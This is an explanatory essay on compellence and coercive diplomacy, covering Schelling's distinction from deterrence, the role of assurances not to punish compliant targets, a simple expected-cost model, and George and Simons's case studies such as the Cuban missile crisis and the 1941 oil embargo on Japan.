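# Compellence and the promise not to punish those who comply

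## What is compellence, and how does it differ from deterrence?

Compellence is the use of threats, or of pain already begun, to make someone do something, such as withdraw an army, release prisoners, pay money, or call off a rebellion. Deterrence uses threats to keep someone from acting in the first place. Both are forms of coercion, which means threatening harm to get someone to choose what the threatener wants. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on bargaining and nuclear strategy, introduced the word "compellence" in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and most later writing on the subject starts from that book. The side that threatens is called the coercer (some authors say "challenger"), and the side under threat is the target.

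Scholars have studied deterrence far more than compellence, the other form of coercion. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, searched political science journals from 1960 to 2006 and found 152 articles on security with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title, and four with "compellence" or "compellent". American policy in the Cold War was to contain the Soviet Union, and researchers mostly studied deterrence, the kind of threat that containment required.

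### Taking and hurting

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book, Schelling (1966) distinguishes coercion from brute force before dividing coercion in two. An army uses brute force when it seizes a town or disarms a regiment. It needs only to be stronger than whoever stands in the way, regardless of what the enemy wants. Schelling notes that brute force works on weeds and floods as well as on people. An army can also hurt people, but this gains nothing directly. It helps only if the victim changes course to avoid being hurt more. Unlike brute force, which succeeds when used, the power to hurt is most effective when held in reserve.

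His most down-to-earth example comes from unarmed combat. A hard enough blow will disable a man, but it will not get him to jail. A "come-along" hold threatens pain but eases as long as he cooperates, so he walks there himself. Brute force cannot get anything that requires the other side's participation, even if only its departure, unless the stronger side is willing to drag the other along.

Coercion requires a kind of bargain. The target must find obeying less bad than the threatened pain, and the coercer must prefer obedience to inflicting that pain. A coercer who wanted only the target's suffering would have no reason to spare it in exchange for obedience. The target must also believe that obeying will spare it the pain, so a threat needs a matching assurance, stated or implied.

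Often you can't tell from an act alone whether it is brute force or coercion. Schelling gives the example of the American campaigns against the Comanches. Hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force and raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, but the losses might have looked much the same. The answer can also depend on whose decision is at issue. German bombs in 1940 might frighten a Londoner into staying away from work. For Churchill's government, which a few casualties were not going to sway, the same bombs reduced output, which made them closer to brute force than to a threat.

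Even people familiar with the subject confuse these terms. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction written for soldiers and officials, describes a draft of the American Joint Chiefs' basic doctrine that reversed the meaning of "compellence" by using it for what Schelling called brute force. Some scholars say "coercion" when they mean compellence alone. Biddle suspects that part of the military's trouble is a dislike of coercion itself, because it leaves the outcome in the enemy's hands and officers believe that they should hold the initiative. Biddle also adds a distinction to Schelling's. In both deterrence and compellence, a coercer can threaten punishment, such as an air strike on something the target values, or denial, which means convincing the target that its military plan will fail.

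### Two cars and a deadline

Schelling coined "compellence" because "coercion" also covered deterrence, "intimidation" was too vague about the behaviour in question, and "compulsion" had the adjective "compulsive". In the book's second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, he uses an example with two cars to explain how compellence differs from deterrence.

A driver who parks across a road makes a passive, deterrent threat, because anyone who wants to get through has to decide whether to crash. A second driver who threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves makes a compellent threat. Stating this threat achieves little, because the second driver still decides whether to collide, and the first can sit and wait. The second driver has to drive too fast to stop in time, so that only the parked driver can prevent the crash. Even this may fail if a car takes longer to start than to stop, because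 by the time the oncoming driver can no longer stop, the parked driver can no longer get out of the way.

So the side that compels has to move first. An army that wants to deter an advance can burn the bridges behind it and wait. To compel a retreat, it has to commit itself to going forward. Schelling's example is an army that sets fire to the grass behind it while the wind blows toward the enemy.

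Often the only way to become committed to an action is to begin it, so compellent punishment often has to continue *until* the target acts, whereas deterrent punishment comes *if* the target acts. A tripwire can threaten damage out of all proportion to what it protects, because the damage never happens if the threat works. A compellent punishment has to be something the coercer can bear to inflict for as long as the target takes to give way. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The captive keeps quiet, and since both know that a dead man can't tell, the pirate puts the knife away and tries something else.

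Slow pressure avoids some of these problems. According to Schelling, a landlord who wants a tenant out does better to cut off the water and electricity than to remove the family by force. In June 1945, French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France meant to annex, and the French announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. Instead of trying to dislodge them, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. This penalty would continue for as long as the troops stayed, and it gave them no attack to fight off. The French army depended entirely on American supplies, so it withdrew.

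Deterrent and compellent threats also differ in their timing. A deterrent threat can stay in force indefinitely, and the coercer hopes never to have to carry it out. A compellent threat with no time limit gives the target no reason to act today. Schelling concludes that it needs a deadline that is long enough for the target to comply but short enough that it has to. The punishment must also fit the schedule of the demand. For example, it makes no sense to threaten bombing next Thursday if the troops have until next month to leave.

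In practice, Sechser reports, compellent threats rarely carry an explicit deadline because leaders like to keep their options open in a crisis, though some threats imply one. Sechser leaves deadlines out of the definition and treats whether a firm date makes success more likely as a question to test. That seems right, and most of Schelling's point still holds. The target needs some reason to hurry, and mounting pressure can provide one without a date.

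### How far is back?

An order to go back is less clear than an order to halt, because it leaves open how far the other side must go. With deterrence, the preparations usually make the demand clear, since a tripwire or a garrison marks the line that the other side must not cross. Schelling contrasts the Western troops in West Berlin, whose purpose was unmistakable, with an imaginary Western expedition to relieve Budapest during the Hungarian uprising of 1956. The Soviets could not have known from the troop movements alone whether, if they gave way, the demand would stop at the city, at Hungary, or somewhere beyond.

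Sometimes the coercer does not know exactly what to demand either. When the United States began bombing North Vietnam in 1965, it wanted the Vietcong, the communist insurgency in the South, to weaken. Schelling supposes that Washington may not have known which kinds of Northern help mattered most, or how much control the North had over the insurgents. It may have been demanding a result and leaving the method to Hanoi, as a father demands better school grades. When the demand is for a result, the two sides can argue for months over whether a government has complied, because it can try and fail, or succeed without trying.

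Compellence also makes it harder to hide giving in. A government that complies with a deterrent threat simply doesn't act, so it can deny that the threat stopped it. China never had to admit that American threats kept it from taking Quemoy, a small island held by Chinese Nationalist troops, and it went on saying that it would take the island when it chose. A government that yields to a compellent threat has to act while everyone is watching. Schelling's best example is the American naval base at Guantanamo, after Castro turned off its water. If a change in the weather had dried up the supply, the United States might have judged the base too expensive to keep and left without embarrassment, but leaving because Castro had cut off the water would have been submission.

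A compellent threat can defeat itself by making compliance look like surrender. Bombing might make Hanoi readier to cut its support for the Vietcong, but it also made any cut more humiliating. Schelling's remedy is to keep the demands private or somewhat vague, so that the target can comply without advertising it. This can worsen the previous difficulty, because a target can't comply if it doesn't know what the coercer wants. He says only that balancing the two takes skill. Some coercers want to humiliate the target, as he thinks Kennedy did to a degree in the Cuban missile crisis.

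### Who is defending what?

Schelling warns against pressing the contrast between passive and active threats too far. Making someone stop what they are already doing falls between deterrence and compellence. The coercer may have to begin the pressure, as in compellence, but the demand may be easy to define, such as no more spy flights over its territory. A blockade aims to compel, but once the ships are in position they can wait. When a war has started and territory is changing hands, both sides may be compelling each other. Alexander George later used a narrower term, "coercive diplomacy", for threats or limited force that aim to make an opponent stop or undo an action without full war.

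Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, raised a more basic problem with the distinction than these borderline cases. They argued that theories of deterrence generally assume leaders can correctly identify themselves as defenders or challengers, and that empirical studies contradict this assumption. American threats against China over Taiwan in the 1950s were deterrent if one accepted the American view that they protected Taiwan, but to Beijing they looked like an attempt to force China to accept the division of its country. In 1903 the United States threatened to defend Panama, which had just revolted against Colombia, from a Colombian invasion. Washington saw this as defence, but Lebow and Stein called it compellence because it forced Colombia to accept the loss of a province.

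Sechser needed a rule for separating compellence from deterrence to build a dataset of 210 compellent threats between states from 1918 to 2001. A threat counts as compellent only if it backs an explicit demand that the target change the existing material state of affairs. A threat that aims to preserve that state of affairs is deterrent, regardless of whose cause is just. By this test the Taiwan threats were deterrent, since Beijing did not hold the island. The Panama threat would not count as compellent either, because Sechser excludes threats that stop a state from restoring a recent status quo.

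The rule has some odd consequences. In 1950 China warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Some scholars call that compellence because Washington had already approved the crossing, but Sechser does not, because the troops had not yet crossed. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on an Aegean islet and warning each other to drop the claim. Those warnings do not count either, because each side had already taken what it was demanding. The dataset also excludes threats between countries already at war, so it cannot test much of what Schelling meant by compellence, including the bombing of North Vietnam.

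This is a sensible trade-off for counting cases, because two researchers applying the rule should get roughly the same list. It does not refute Lebow and Stein, whose point is about how leaders see their own position, and Sechser says explicitly that the definition implies no judgment about rightful ownership. Anyone trying to predict how a target will react still has to consider what the target thinks it already owns.

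### Is compellence harder?

Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence, and Sechser collects four reasons. Schelling argued that a coercer who must make the first move is less believable than one who can wait for the target to move. Barry Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat invites further demands, while respecting a deterrent threat does not. Robert Art pointed to honour, arguing that compellence inflicts more pain and humiliation and so stirs more passion in the target. The last reason is psychological. People tend to fight harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain of the same size, and compellence usually requires them to give up something they have.

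The reasons compellence is harder than deterrence depend on different things. The burden of the first move depends on the physical situation, on which side is already in place and which has to move. Honour and loss aversion depend on what the target regards as its own, so the dispute over the status quo matters here too. A government that already considers an island its property may feel a warning to keep off as a loss and an insult, even though the warning would count as deterrence in every dataset. If so, some deterrent threats should be about as hard to make work as compellent ones.

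The argument from honour is part of a wider puzzle about how targets respond to coercion. Threats and force increase the expected harm from resisting, so they should lower a target's resolve, yet they often seem to raise it. *Coercion and Provocation* calls this effect provocation, proposes a theory of it based on reputation and honour, and uses survey experiments to test whether it exists and what might explain it. Rival explanations include sunk-cost reasoning and the possibility that a threat reveals new information. Even if threats do backfire in this way, that would not show that compellent threats backfire more often than deterrent ones.

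Compellence and deterrence are hard to compare by success rate because only compellence has an estimate of this kind. Biddle cites Alexander Downes's review of five empirical studies, which put compellence's success rate at about 35 percent. Pauly and Weiss (2025), in *How Coercive Diplomacy Works*, give the same figure and call compellence particularly difficult. Successful compellence is visible because one side makes a demand and the other then acts, but Sechser observes that some of the most important deterrent threats work without being stated. A researcher who counts only the deterrent threats that surfaced in a crisis will miss these successes and underestimate deterrence. Counting every peaceful year as a success would overestimate it, since many of those years would have been peaceful anyway. The Soviet Union, for example, never invaded Western Europe, but it always maintained that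 it had never meant to.

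## Why does a threat need a promise?

Compellence is hard partly because the threat must come with a promise not to punish those who comply. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling argues that a threat works by giving someone a choice, and there is no choice unless the two options lead to different results. "One more step and I shoot" can stop an intruder only if he believes he won't be shot if he stops. Schelling allows one exception, which is that a man who means to shoot whatever happens can still keep others back if staying back puts them out of range.

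In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls this promise coercive assurance. It differs from reassurance, in which a government tells a nervous neighbour that it means no harm, because a coercer does mean harm and needs the target to believe it. Assurance also differs from a reward. A government that lifts sanctions is ending a punishment, although researchers often count this as an inducement, alongside aid and bribes.

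Some threats come with no assurance. Around the time of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, a senior Bush administration official was asked what Iran should learn from the war. The official replied, "Take a number." Iran may well have believed the threat, but it contained no demand, so Iran could not tell what, if anything, would spare it an attack. Pauly does not count such threats as coercion.

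Schelling gives some more familiar examples in a footnote. Governments that want rebels to surrender often have to offer a believable amnesty. Similarly, libraries and tax offices forgive latecomers during campaigns to recover books or arrears. Schelling also admits that, like King Lear, he tried to control his children with vague warnings about his anger. One child was beginning to take the warning seriously when another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already", and the threat stopped working. Pauly finds the same logic in King Lear, where the fool complains of being whipped for telling the truth, for lying and for keeping quiet, and so says what he likes.

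### Why deterrence has it easier

In deterrence, the coercer keeps its promise every day that the target stays behind the line and nobody shoots, so by the time a crisis comes, the target may have years of evidence. Compellence offers no such record, because the promise is about what the coercer will do after a concession that the target hasn't yet made. "Move back a mile and I won't shoot" also has to mean that the coercer won't use the same threat to get a second mile. The target can't check either part until it has moved. Schelling thinks it is hard for a coercer to demonstrate in advance that it will keep such a promise, except perhaps through a long record of keeping its word, and he notes that ordinary blackmailers have the same trouble.

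Once the coercer has started to inflict pain, it has to be able to stop. Schelling warns that an energetic campaign disturbs the situation and tempts the coercer to change its aims halfway through, so it may abandon even a promise it made honestly at the start. If compliance means months of good behaviour, the coercer also needs a promise from the target, which could otherwise stop complying as soon as the pressure ends. Schelling cites Lord Portal's account of British aircraft bombing the villages of rebellious Arab tribes after warning the people to leave. The British demanded a fine and hostages as well as an end to the tribes' raids, partly so that they could enforce the terms later without bombing again.

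Deterrence can also run into the assurance problem. A state that thinks its enemy is about to attack anyway gains nothing by holding back and has good reason to strike first. Something like this happened in early 1917, when Germany resumed submarine attacks on American ships and helped bring the United States into the First World War. The political scientist Scott Wolford argues that German leaders had come to see American entry as largely inevitable because the United States had such a large financial stake in Germany's enemies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro cite this account in their survey of earlier work in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. On this reading, the American threat failed even though the Germans believed it, because they expected the United States to enter the war whatever they did.

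Despite examples like these, most research on coercion has focused on how to make threats believable. Pauly attributes this partly to the Cold War, when the pressing problem was convincing Moscow that Washington would fight for its allies. Theorists also tended to assume that assurance is automatic. Because punishment also hurts the coercer, a coercer that has got what it wanted should have no reason to punish. That assumption is a reasonable start, but coercers do sometimes punish targets that have complied, either in bad faith or because they have lost control of their allies.

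Official documents also emphasize threats over assurances. Pauly counted both in American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 and found about thirteen times as many threats. The count probably overstates the neglect of assurances, because it misses some that are implied. But an implied assurance gives the target less information than a written one.

### When does it pay to give in?

On the podcast Trending Globally, Pauly said that a target weighs whether it will be punished if it refuses and whether it will be punished even if it complies. Cebul and his co-authors describe a similar pair of questions, but their second is whether the coercer will refrain from further demands. They call a coercive attempt balanced when the target finds both the threat and the assurance credible.

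A little algebra makes it easier to see how the two fit together. This is a simplification for illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Let *v* be what the target loses by giving in, including any humiliation, and let *H* be the harm that the coercer threatens. Let *p* be the chance, as the target sees it, that the harm will come if it defies, and *q* the chance that the harm will come even if it complies. Defiance then costs the target *pH* on average, and compliance costs it *v* + *qH*. The target complies when

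(*p* − *q*)*H* > *v*.

Suppose that *v* is 20, *H* is 100 and *p* is 0.9. The target loses 90 on average if it defies the coercer, so it complies as long as *q* is below 0.7. Even if it thinks the coercer will probably break its word, with *q* at 0.6, it does better by complying. An imperfect assurance is enough if it keeps *q* far enough below *p*.

Doubling the harm to 200 raises the limit on *q* from 0.7 to 0.8, and a harm of 2,000 raises it to 0.89. But no increase in *H* can raise the limit above *p*, which is 0.9. If the target thinks punishment is as likely after compliance as after defiance, a worse punishment gives it no more reason to comply.

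Pauly makes much the same argument in words and calls compliance a "concession gamble". In this account, targets will accept a higher risk of betrayal to escape a worse punishment, but they always need some assurance. In 2003, for example, Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons programme after the United States invaded neighbouring Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly argues that the threat was severe enough for a weak assurance to suffice, and that Iran conceded only in part, moving the programme underground and into work that was easier to deny. This explanation is consistent with the claim that targets always need assurance, but it also makes the claim hard to test, because after any concession a researcher can say that the target must have seen some chance of being left alone.

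A coercer can also defeat its own threat by strengthening it. Suppose again that the harm is 100 and the cost is 20, with *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.5. The gap of 0.4 is worth 40, so the target complies. Now suppose the coercer masses troops on the border to show that it is serious, which raises *p* to 1. Those troops can invade whatever the target does, so *q* rises too, say to 0.85. The gap shrinks to 0.15, which is worth only 15. That is less than the cost of 20, so the target defies the threat even though it fully believes it.

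Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. How much it matters depends on the sizes of the two changes. If the troops had moved *q* only from 0.5 to 0.55, the gap would have widened to 0.45 and the threat would have worked better than before. In the bad case, the coercer could still win compliance by raising the harm above about 133, if *q* rose no further. So the dilemma doesn't imply that harsher threats always backfire. There is evidence that a coercer's power alone can weaken its assurances, but we can't tell from the algebra how often the effect is large enough to matter.

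The rule assumes the harm is the same size whether or not the target complies, though a target that has handed over its weapons may suffer more than one that kept them. It also treats *q* as fixed, though the concession itself might change it. Finally, it counts only future harm. A coercer that has already destroyed most of what the target values has little left to threaten, which is why Schelling warns against a campaign that leaves the opponent with nothing to lose.

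### Four reasons to refuse

Refusals look much alike from the outside, even when their causes differ. Pauly sorts the explanations for failed coercion into four kinds, and each can be written as a change to the rule. The table starts with a case in which the target complies, then changes one thing at a time while keeping the harm fixed at 100.

| Situation | Cost of giving in (*v*) | *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*)*H* | Target |
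|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40 | complies |
| Threat not believed | 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | defies |
| Demand too large | 50 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40 | defies |
| Concession weakens the target later | 20 now, 25 later | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40 | defies |
| Punishment expected anyway | 20 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | defies |

Strategists have mostly studied threats that the target does not believe. A leader can make such a threat more credible by issuing it in public, so that backing down would be embarrassing, by mobilising an army at great expense, or by destroying the bridges the army would need to retreat. These steps raise *p*, but they don't help with a target that already expects to be punished even if it complies. Pauly thinks hawkish officials often miss this when they respond to each refusal by calling for more pressure.

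When the demand is too large, a better promise may not help either. If a government would lose more by complying than it expects to lose by fighting, it will refuse even if *q* is zero. Pauly's example is a demand for regime change: "Targets do not commit suicide for fear of death." Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* explains why a coercer might ask for so much. Coercers want the largest concession they can get and also want to avoid war, but larger demands make war more likely. Some coercers will gamble on a large demand and lose.

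More information about the other side does not always prevent this. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain before the Second World War. Britain and France kept making concessions to Germany while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give, which made war more likely. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

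### Concessions that cost future strength

A target may be able to tolerate a concession today and still refuse it because of what it will lead to. This is a commitment problem, where a deal fails because one side will later have a reason to break it and nothing can stop that side from doing so. The political scientist James Fearon gave the idea its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which asks why two states would fight when war is costly and both would prefer some settlement. One of his answers is that neither state can make the other keep to the settlement, since no authority stands above them.

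His main case is a state that is losing ground to a rival. Suppose the two are dividing land that yields 1 unit a year, and each year counts for nine tenths as much as the year before, so holding all the land forever is worth 10. The declining state would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 30 percent chance from next year on. War would reduce its payoff by 2, so fighting today is worth 70 percent of 10, minus 2, or 5.

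Both sides would be better off with a permanent split that gave the declining state 60 percent than with a war. The split is worth 6 to the declining state and 4 to its rival, which could expect less than 3 from a war. But the rival can break the agreement next year, when a war would be worth only 1 to the declining state, which would then have to accept any offer slightly better than that. Even if the rival handed over all the land for the first year, waiting would be worth only 1 plus nine tenths of 1, or 1.9, to the declining state, so it fights now.

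Fearon stresses that the two states in this example understand each other's motives perfectly, and that their mistrust comes from their situation. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it expects no attack. A rival that proved its good intentions beyond doubt would still have the same reason to ask for more next year.

In coercion, the concession itself can shift power. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it gave up its border fortifications along with the land. The Kingdom of Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876, and its sugar industry came to depend on American buyers. When the agreement came up for renewal, Washington used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary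 for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they believed he would use the islands to press them for more, and the Soviet Union went to war with them.

Finland is an ambiguous example, though. Fearon also cites it as a small state fighting a losing war to earn a reputation for being hard to subdue, and Pauly uses it the same way. Both motives may have been at work, and the refusal alone is not enough to tell them apart.

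Fear of further demands does not always lead to war. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where each state's current land determines its chance of winning a future war. If a small transfer of land changes those chances only slightly, the stronger side can always find a demand small enough that the other would rather concede than fight. The result is gradual appeasement, or "salami tactics", in which the weaker side gives up land bit by bit. The concessions stop at a rough balance if extra land adds little to military strength, but if it adds a lot, the side that starts out weaker loses all or nearly all of its land without ever fighting.

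War becomes possible in this model when a concession can't be divided into small steps. The first foothold across a river or mountain range, for example, might bring a sudden jump in military advantage. Powell argues more generally that large, rapid shifts in power, whether from economic growth or from the concession itself, lie behind preventive wars, some surprise attacks, and disputes over places such as the Golan Heights. By this reasoning, a coercer that demands a whole line of fortresses at once may be refused where a series of small demands would have succeeded.

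### Is a broken promise a commitment problem too?

The fourth cause in Pauly's list, that the target expects to be punished even if it complies, resembles the third, and scholars disagree about how to divide them. Pauly treats assurance as a special kind of commitment problem, distinguished by its timing. A government under sanctions might worry that the coercer won't lift them at all, or that it will lift them and reimpose them a few years later. Pauly thinks the immediate worry matters more, because a target that expects relief now may accept the deal despite its long-term fears, but easing those fears won't help if it expects the punishment to continue regardless.

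Cebul and colleagues treat the commitment problem as an especially stark case of weak assurance, rather than the reverse. It arises when a deal would greatly shift the balance of power. But a coercer that is already far stronger may have trouble making its promise credible even when the concession hardly changes that balance. Schelling did not make this distinction, and his idea of assurance covered both the promise not to punish a target that complies and the promise not to demand more from it.

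Pauly's distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A coercer can answer the immediate worry by lifting sanctions on the day the target complies, but that does nothing about a loss of fortifications. It is less clear that the immediate worry must come first, because under the rule a large enough future loss added to *v* makes a threat fail just as a high *q* does.

### When does the promise need saying?

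*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017) models when states use threats and when they use assurances. Threats are useful in most disputes because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat can win a better deal within that range. Assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them. That can happen when power is shifting, as in Fearon's example, or when the two sides place too little value on compromises, such as splitting a disputed harbour when half of it may be of little use to anyone.

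This argument and Schelling's are mostly about different things. Schelling's point is that the target has to believe compliance will spare it, and it may believe that without being told. In the rule, *q* is sometimes already low enough. Kydd and McManus ask when a state has to do something more. Pauly objects to studying only the assurances that leaders choose to state, because unstated ones also vary in how believable they are.

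The model by Cebul and colleagues also needs a reason for the target to believe the coercer, so it assumes that leaders who break a public assurance face an audience cost, meaning they are punished politically at home. They doubt that this matters much, since other researchers have questioned whether audience costs make for strong signals. An audience cost also depends on a public that objects to the broken promise. In September 1938 Hitler announced that the Sudetenland was the last territorial demand he had to make in Europe. He sent troops into Prague the following March, and no one in Germany was in a position to punish him for it.

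## What did Alexander George find about coercive diplomacy?

Schelling used history mainly to illustrate an argument. Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford University, thought theorists of coercion had drawn too much on game theory and too little on past crises. He studied those crises to learn why some threats work and others fail.

George had a practical reason for studying coercive diplomacy. In October 1962 President Kennedy got the Soviet Union to take its nuclear missiles out of Cuba without a war, and some American officials concluded that opponents would back down if a president showed enough nerve. Less than three years later, President Johnson bombed North Vietnam but failed to make it stop helping the Vietcong. George, Hall and Simons (1971), in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, compared these two crises with a third, in Laos in 1961. The second edition, George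 and Simons's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), added four more American cases: Japan before Pearl Harbor, Nicaragua and Libya in the 1980s, and Iraq's occupation of Kuwait. George (1992), in *Forceful Persuasion*, briefly previewed the enlarged study.

### A narrower idea than compellence

George limited coercive diplomacy to defensive threats, which respond to something an opponent has already begun. He used "blackmail" for threats that make a victim hand over something of its own. He avoided Schelling's term "compellence" because it covers both kinds of threat, and because it suggested to him a reliance on threats alone, whereas he wanted to include persuasion and compromise.

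The coercer may ask the opponent to stop short of its goal, to give back what it has taken, or to change its government. Each demand is harder to obtain than the one before. George thought the third stretched the concept of coercive diplomacy to its limit, because it can look much like an offensive threat.

Coercive diplomacy can include some force, but only enough to show that more may follow. In April 1961, when communist forces were advancing in Laos, Kennedy ordered the American "civilian advisers" there to put on military uniforms. If the coercer gives up on persuading the opponent and goes to war to defeat it, coercive diplomacy has failed, even if the coercer wins.

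Lebow and Stein's point about who is defending what also applies to George's work. Cuba's government had agreed to take the Soviet missiles, so a demand that Washington saw as defensive could look to Havana like an order to disarm. In all of George's cases, the coercer believed it was resisting someone else's challenge, so we can't assume his findings apply to a conqueror demanding surrender.

### Ways of applying pressure

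A leader using coercive diplomacy has to decide what to demand, whether to make the matter urgent, what punishment to threaten, and whether to offer anything in return. The demand affects how hard both sides will fight. George argues that if Kennedy had demanded that the Soviets give up all influence in Cuba, they would have resisted much harder than they did over the missiles.

A full ultimatum contains a demand, a deadline and a threat of punishment. In a tacit ultimatum, the coercer implies the deadline or the threat, for instance by moving troops. In a "gradual turning of the screw", the coercer warns that the pressure will rise step by step but sets no date. The weakest form is "try-and-see", where the coercer makes a demand, takes one step, and waits for the result before deciding on another. The coercer can add an offer to any of these, which makes it a "carrot-and-stick" approach.

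George classes the pressure in Laos as strong and Johnson's bombing of North Vietnam as weak, even though the air raids did far more damage than an order to put on uniforms. His labels have little to do with the amount of force. The order in Laos came with a believable threat that American troops would soon follow, while Johnson moved slowly from one set of targets to the next and never gave Hanoi a deadline.

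George and Simons judged the seven cases as follows.

| Case | American demand | Form of pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Leave China and give up regional ambitions | Tacit ultimatum | Failure |
| Laos, 1961 | Stop advancing and accept a ceasefire | Tacit ultimatum | Success |
| Cuba, 1962 | Remove the missiles | Try-and-see, then ultimatum | Success |
| North Vietnam, 1965 | Stop helping the Vietcong | Try-and-see | Failure |
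| Nicaragua, 1980s | Change the government | Weaker forms | Ambiguous |
| Libya, 1986 | Stop supporting terrorism | Weaker forms | Ambiguous |
| Iraq, 1990–91 | Leave Kuwait | Gradual pressure, then ultimatum | Failure |

Both clear successes involved an ultimatum of some kind, but so did two of the three clear failures. George and Simons doubted that coercive diplomacy needs an ultimatum, though they admitted that they could not settle the question from their cases.

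### Thirteen days in October

After American spy planes found the missiles in Cuba, Kennedy and a group of advisers spent six days deciding what to do. Some wanted to bomb the missiles. Kennedy chose to demand their removal and to begin with a naval blockade to stop further weapons from arriving, which he announced on 22 October. He did not ask for an end to Castro's government or to the Soviet role on the island.

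The blockade's obvious weakness was that 42 missiles had already arrived. But it let Kennedy show that he would risk a fight while giving Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, time to think. It also worked like an ultimatum without a deadline. Because the American navy lay between the Soviet ships and Cuba, Khrushchev could only find out whether Kennedy was bluffing by sending his ships into the blockade. On 24 October the ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back.

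George sees a conflict in this case between coercing an opponent and keeping a crisis under control. Coercion depends on urgency, but handling a crisis safely requires pauses so that each side can read the other's moves. Kennedy slowed events down, and the Soviets used the time to get the missiles ready. By Friday 26 October, the advocates of an air strike were gaining support.

That day the Soviets opened the bargaining. Kennedy had put off any talk of concessions until Khrushchev believed he was serious, and had discouraged his advisers from discussing what they might concede. An official at the Soviet embassy suggested, through an American journalist, that the Soviet Union could remove its missiles if the United States publicly pledged not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev proposed much the same in a private letter that evening. On Saturday morning he sent a second letter, which was public and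 also asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey. Later that day a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba.

Kennedy feared that the two sides were losing control of events and turned to an ultimatum. His brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that Moscow had to commit by the next day to removing the missiles from Cuba, or the United States would remove them itself. In return, the United States would pledge not to invade Cuba. Robert Kennedy also told him privately that the American missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months, provided that Moscow did not present this as part of a bargain. Khrushchev accepted on Sunday morning, and the missiles had left Turkey by the following spring.

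George describes the pledge not to invade Cuba as a carrot, but it was also an assurance, because it addressed the fear that Cuba would be easier to attack without the missiles. The promise to remove American missiles from Turkey was a more ordinary concession. Khrushchev settled even though this promise lacked the audience cost that Cebul and colleagues built into their model, since the American public could not have punished Kennedy for breaking a secret promise.

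The Cuban missile crisis could easily have gone differently. George points out that Khrushchev could have stopped work on the missile sites without dismantling them. The American sense of urgency would have faded, and he could have taken his time bargaining for larger concessions. Khrushchev's letter of acceptance mentions an earlier order to stop the work. George can't tell whether Khrushchev gave that order or only wanted the retreat to look like his own decision.

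### The oil embargo on Japan

The American demand on Japan in 1941 was as clear as the one over Cuba, and the pressure created at least as much urgency. But the United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China and give up its hope of dominating the region. Japan's military ran on American oil, but President Roosevelt had held back from an embargo because he thought it might provoke Japan into seizing the oil of the Dutch East Indies. Late in July, Assistant Secretary of State Dean Acheson refused to license any oil sales. This went against what Roosevelt had loosely decided, but he let the refusal stand.

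The embargo left Japan's leaders a few months, while they still had fuel, to choose between retreating and fighting for a new supply. They chose war against a stronger country, knowing it was very risky. George and Simons mainly blame the size of the demand. Under the earlier rule, Japan stood to lose so much by giving in that even a fully credible promise of relief might not have been enough.

They do wonder whether Japan's civilian leaders would have responded to assurances similar to a temporary compromise that Washington considered and dropped in November. They also grant that the two countries' ambitions may have made war inevitable. The case is good evidence that an excessive demand can turn pressure into war. Because the demand alone could explain the refusal, the case is poor evidence about assurance.

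### Eight conditions

From the seven cases George and Simons drew eight conditions that favour success:

- The coercer is clear about what it wants.
- It cares enough to accept the costs and risks.
- The opponent believes that the coercer cares more about the dispute than it does itself.
- The opponent feels that it has to respond soon.
- The coercer has strong leadership.
- It has enough support at home and abroad.
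- The opponent fears an escalation that it could not accept.
- The terms for ending the crisis are precise.

Assurance falls under the last of these. The opponent may suspect that the coercer will interpret the deal more broadly than agreed or renew the pressure to get more. George and Simons think the opponent may need specific and reliable assurances before it gives in. In Laos, for example, the Kennedy administration told the Soviets that it would withdraw its military mission and send all aid through an international body if the communist governments did likewise.

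In 1971, George and colleagues argued that an offer must be binding enough to remove the suspicion that the coercer will drop it once the crisis is over. George considered three conditions especially significant: the balance of motivation, urgency and the fear of escalation. The 1994 edition added precise terms to these conditions. Even in that edition, the three beliefs a coercer should try to create are that it cares more, that the punishment is real and severe, and that time is short, and they do not include the belief that compliance will bring safety.

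George's claim is weaker than Schelling's or Pauly's. He treats assurance as something an opponent may need in some crises, and he is more concerned with further demands than with punishment despite compliance. He and Simons also saw no use for precise terms when the demand is extreme. For example, the Reagan administration's demands threatened Nicaragua's government more than the punishment did, and stating them exactly would not have made them easier to accept.

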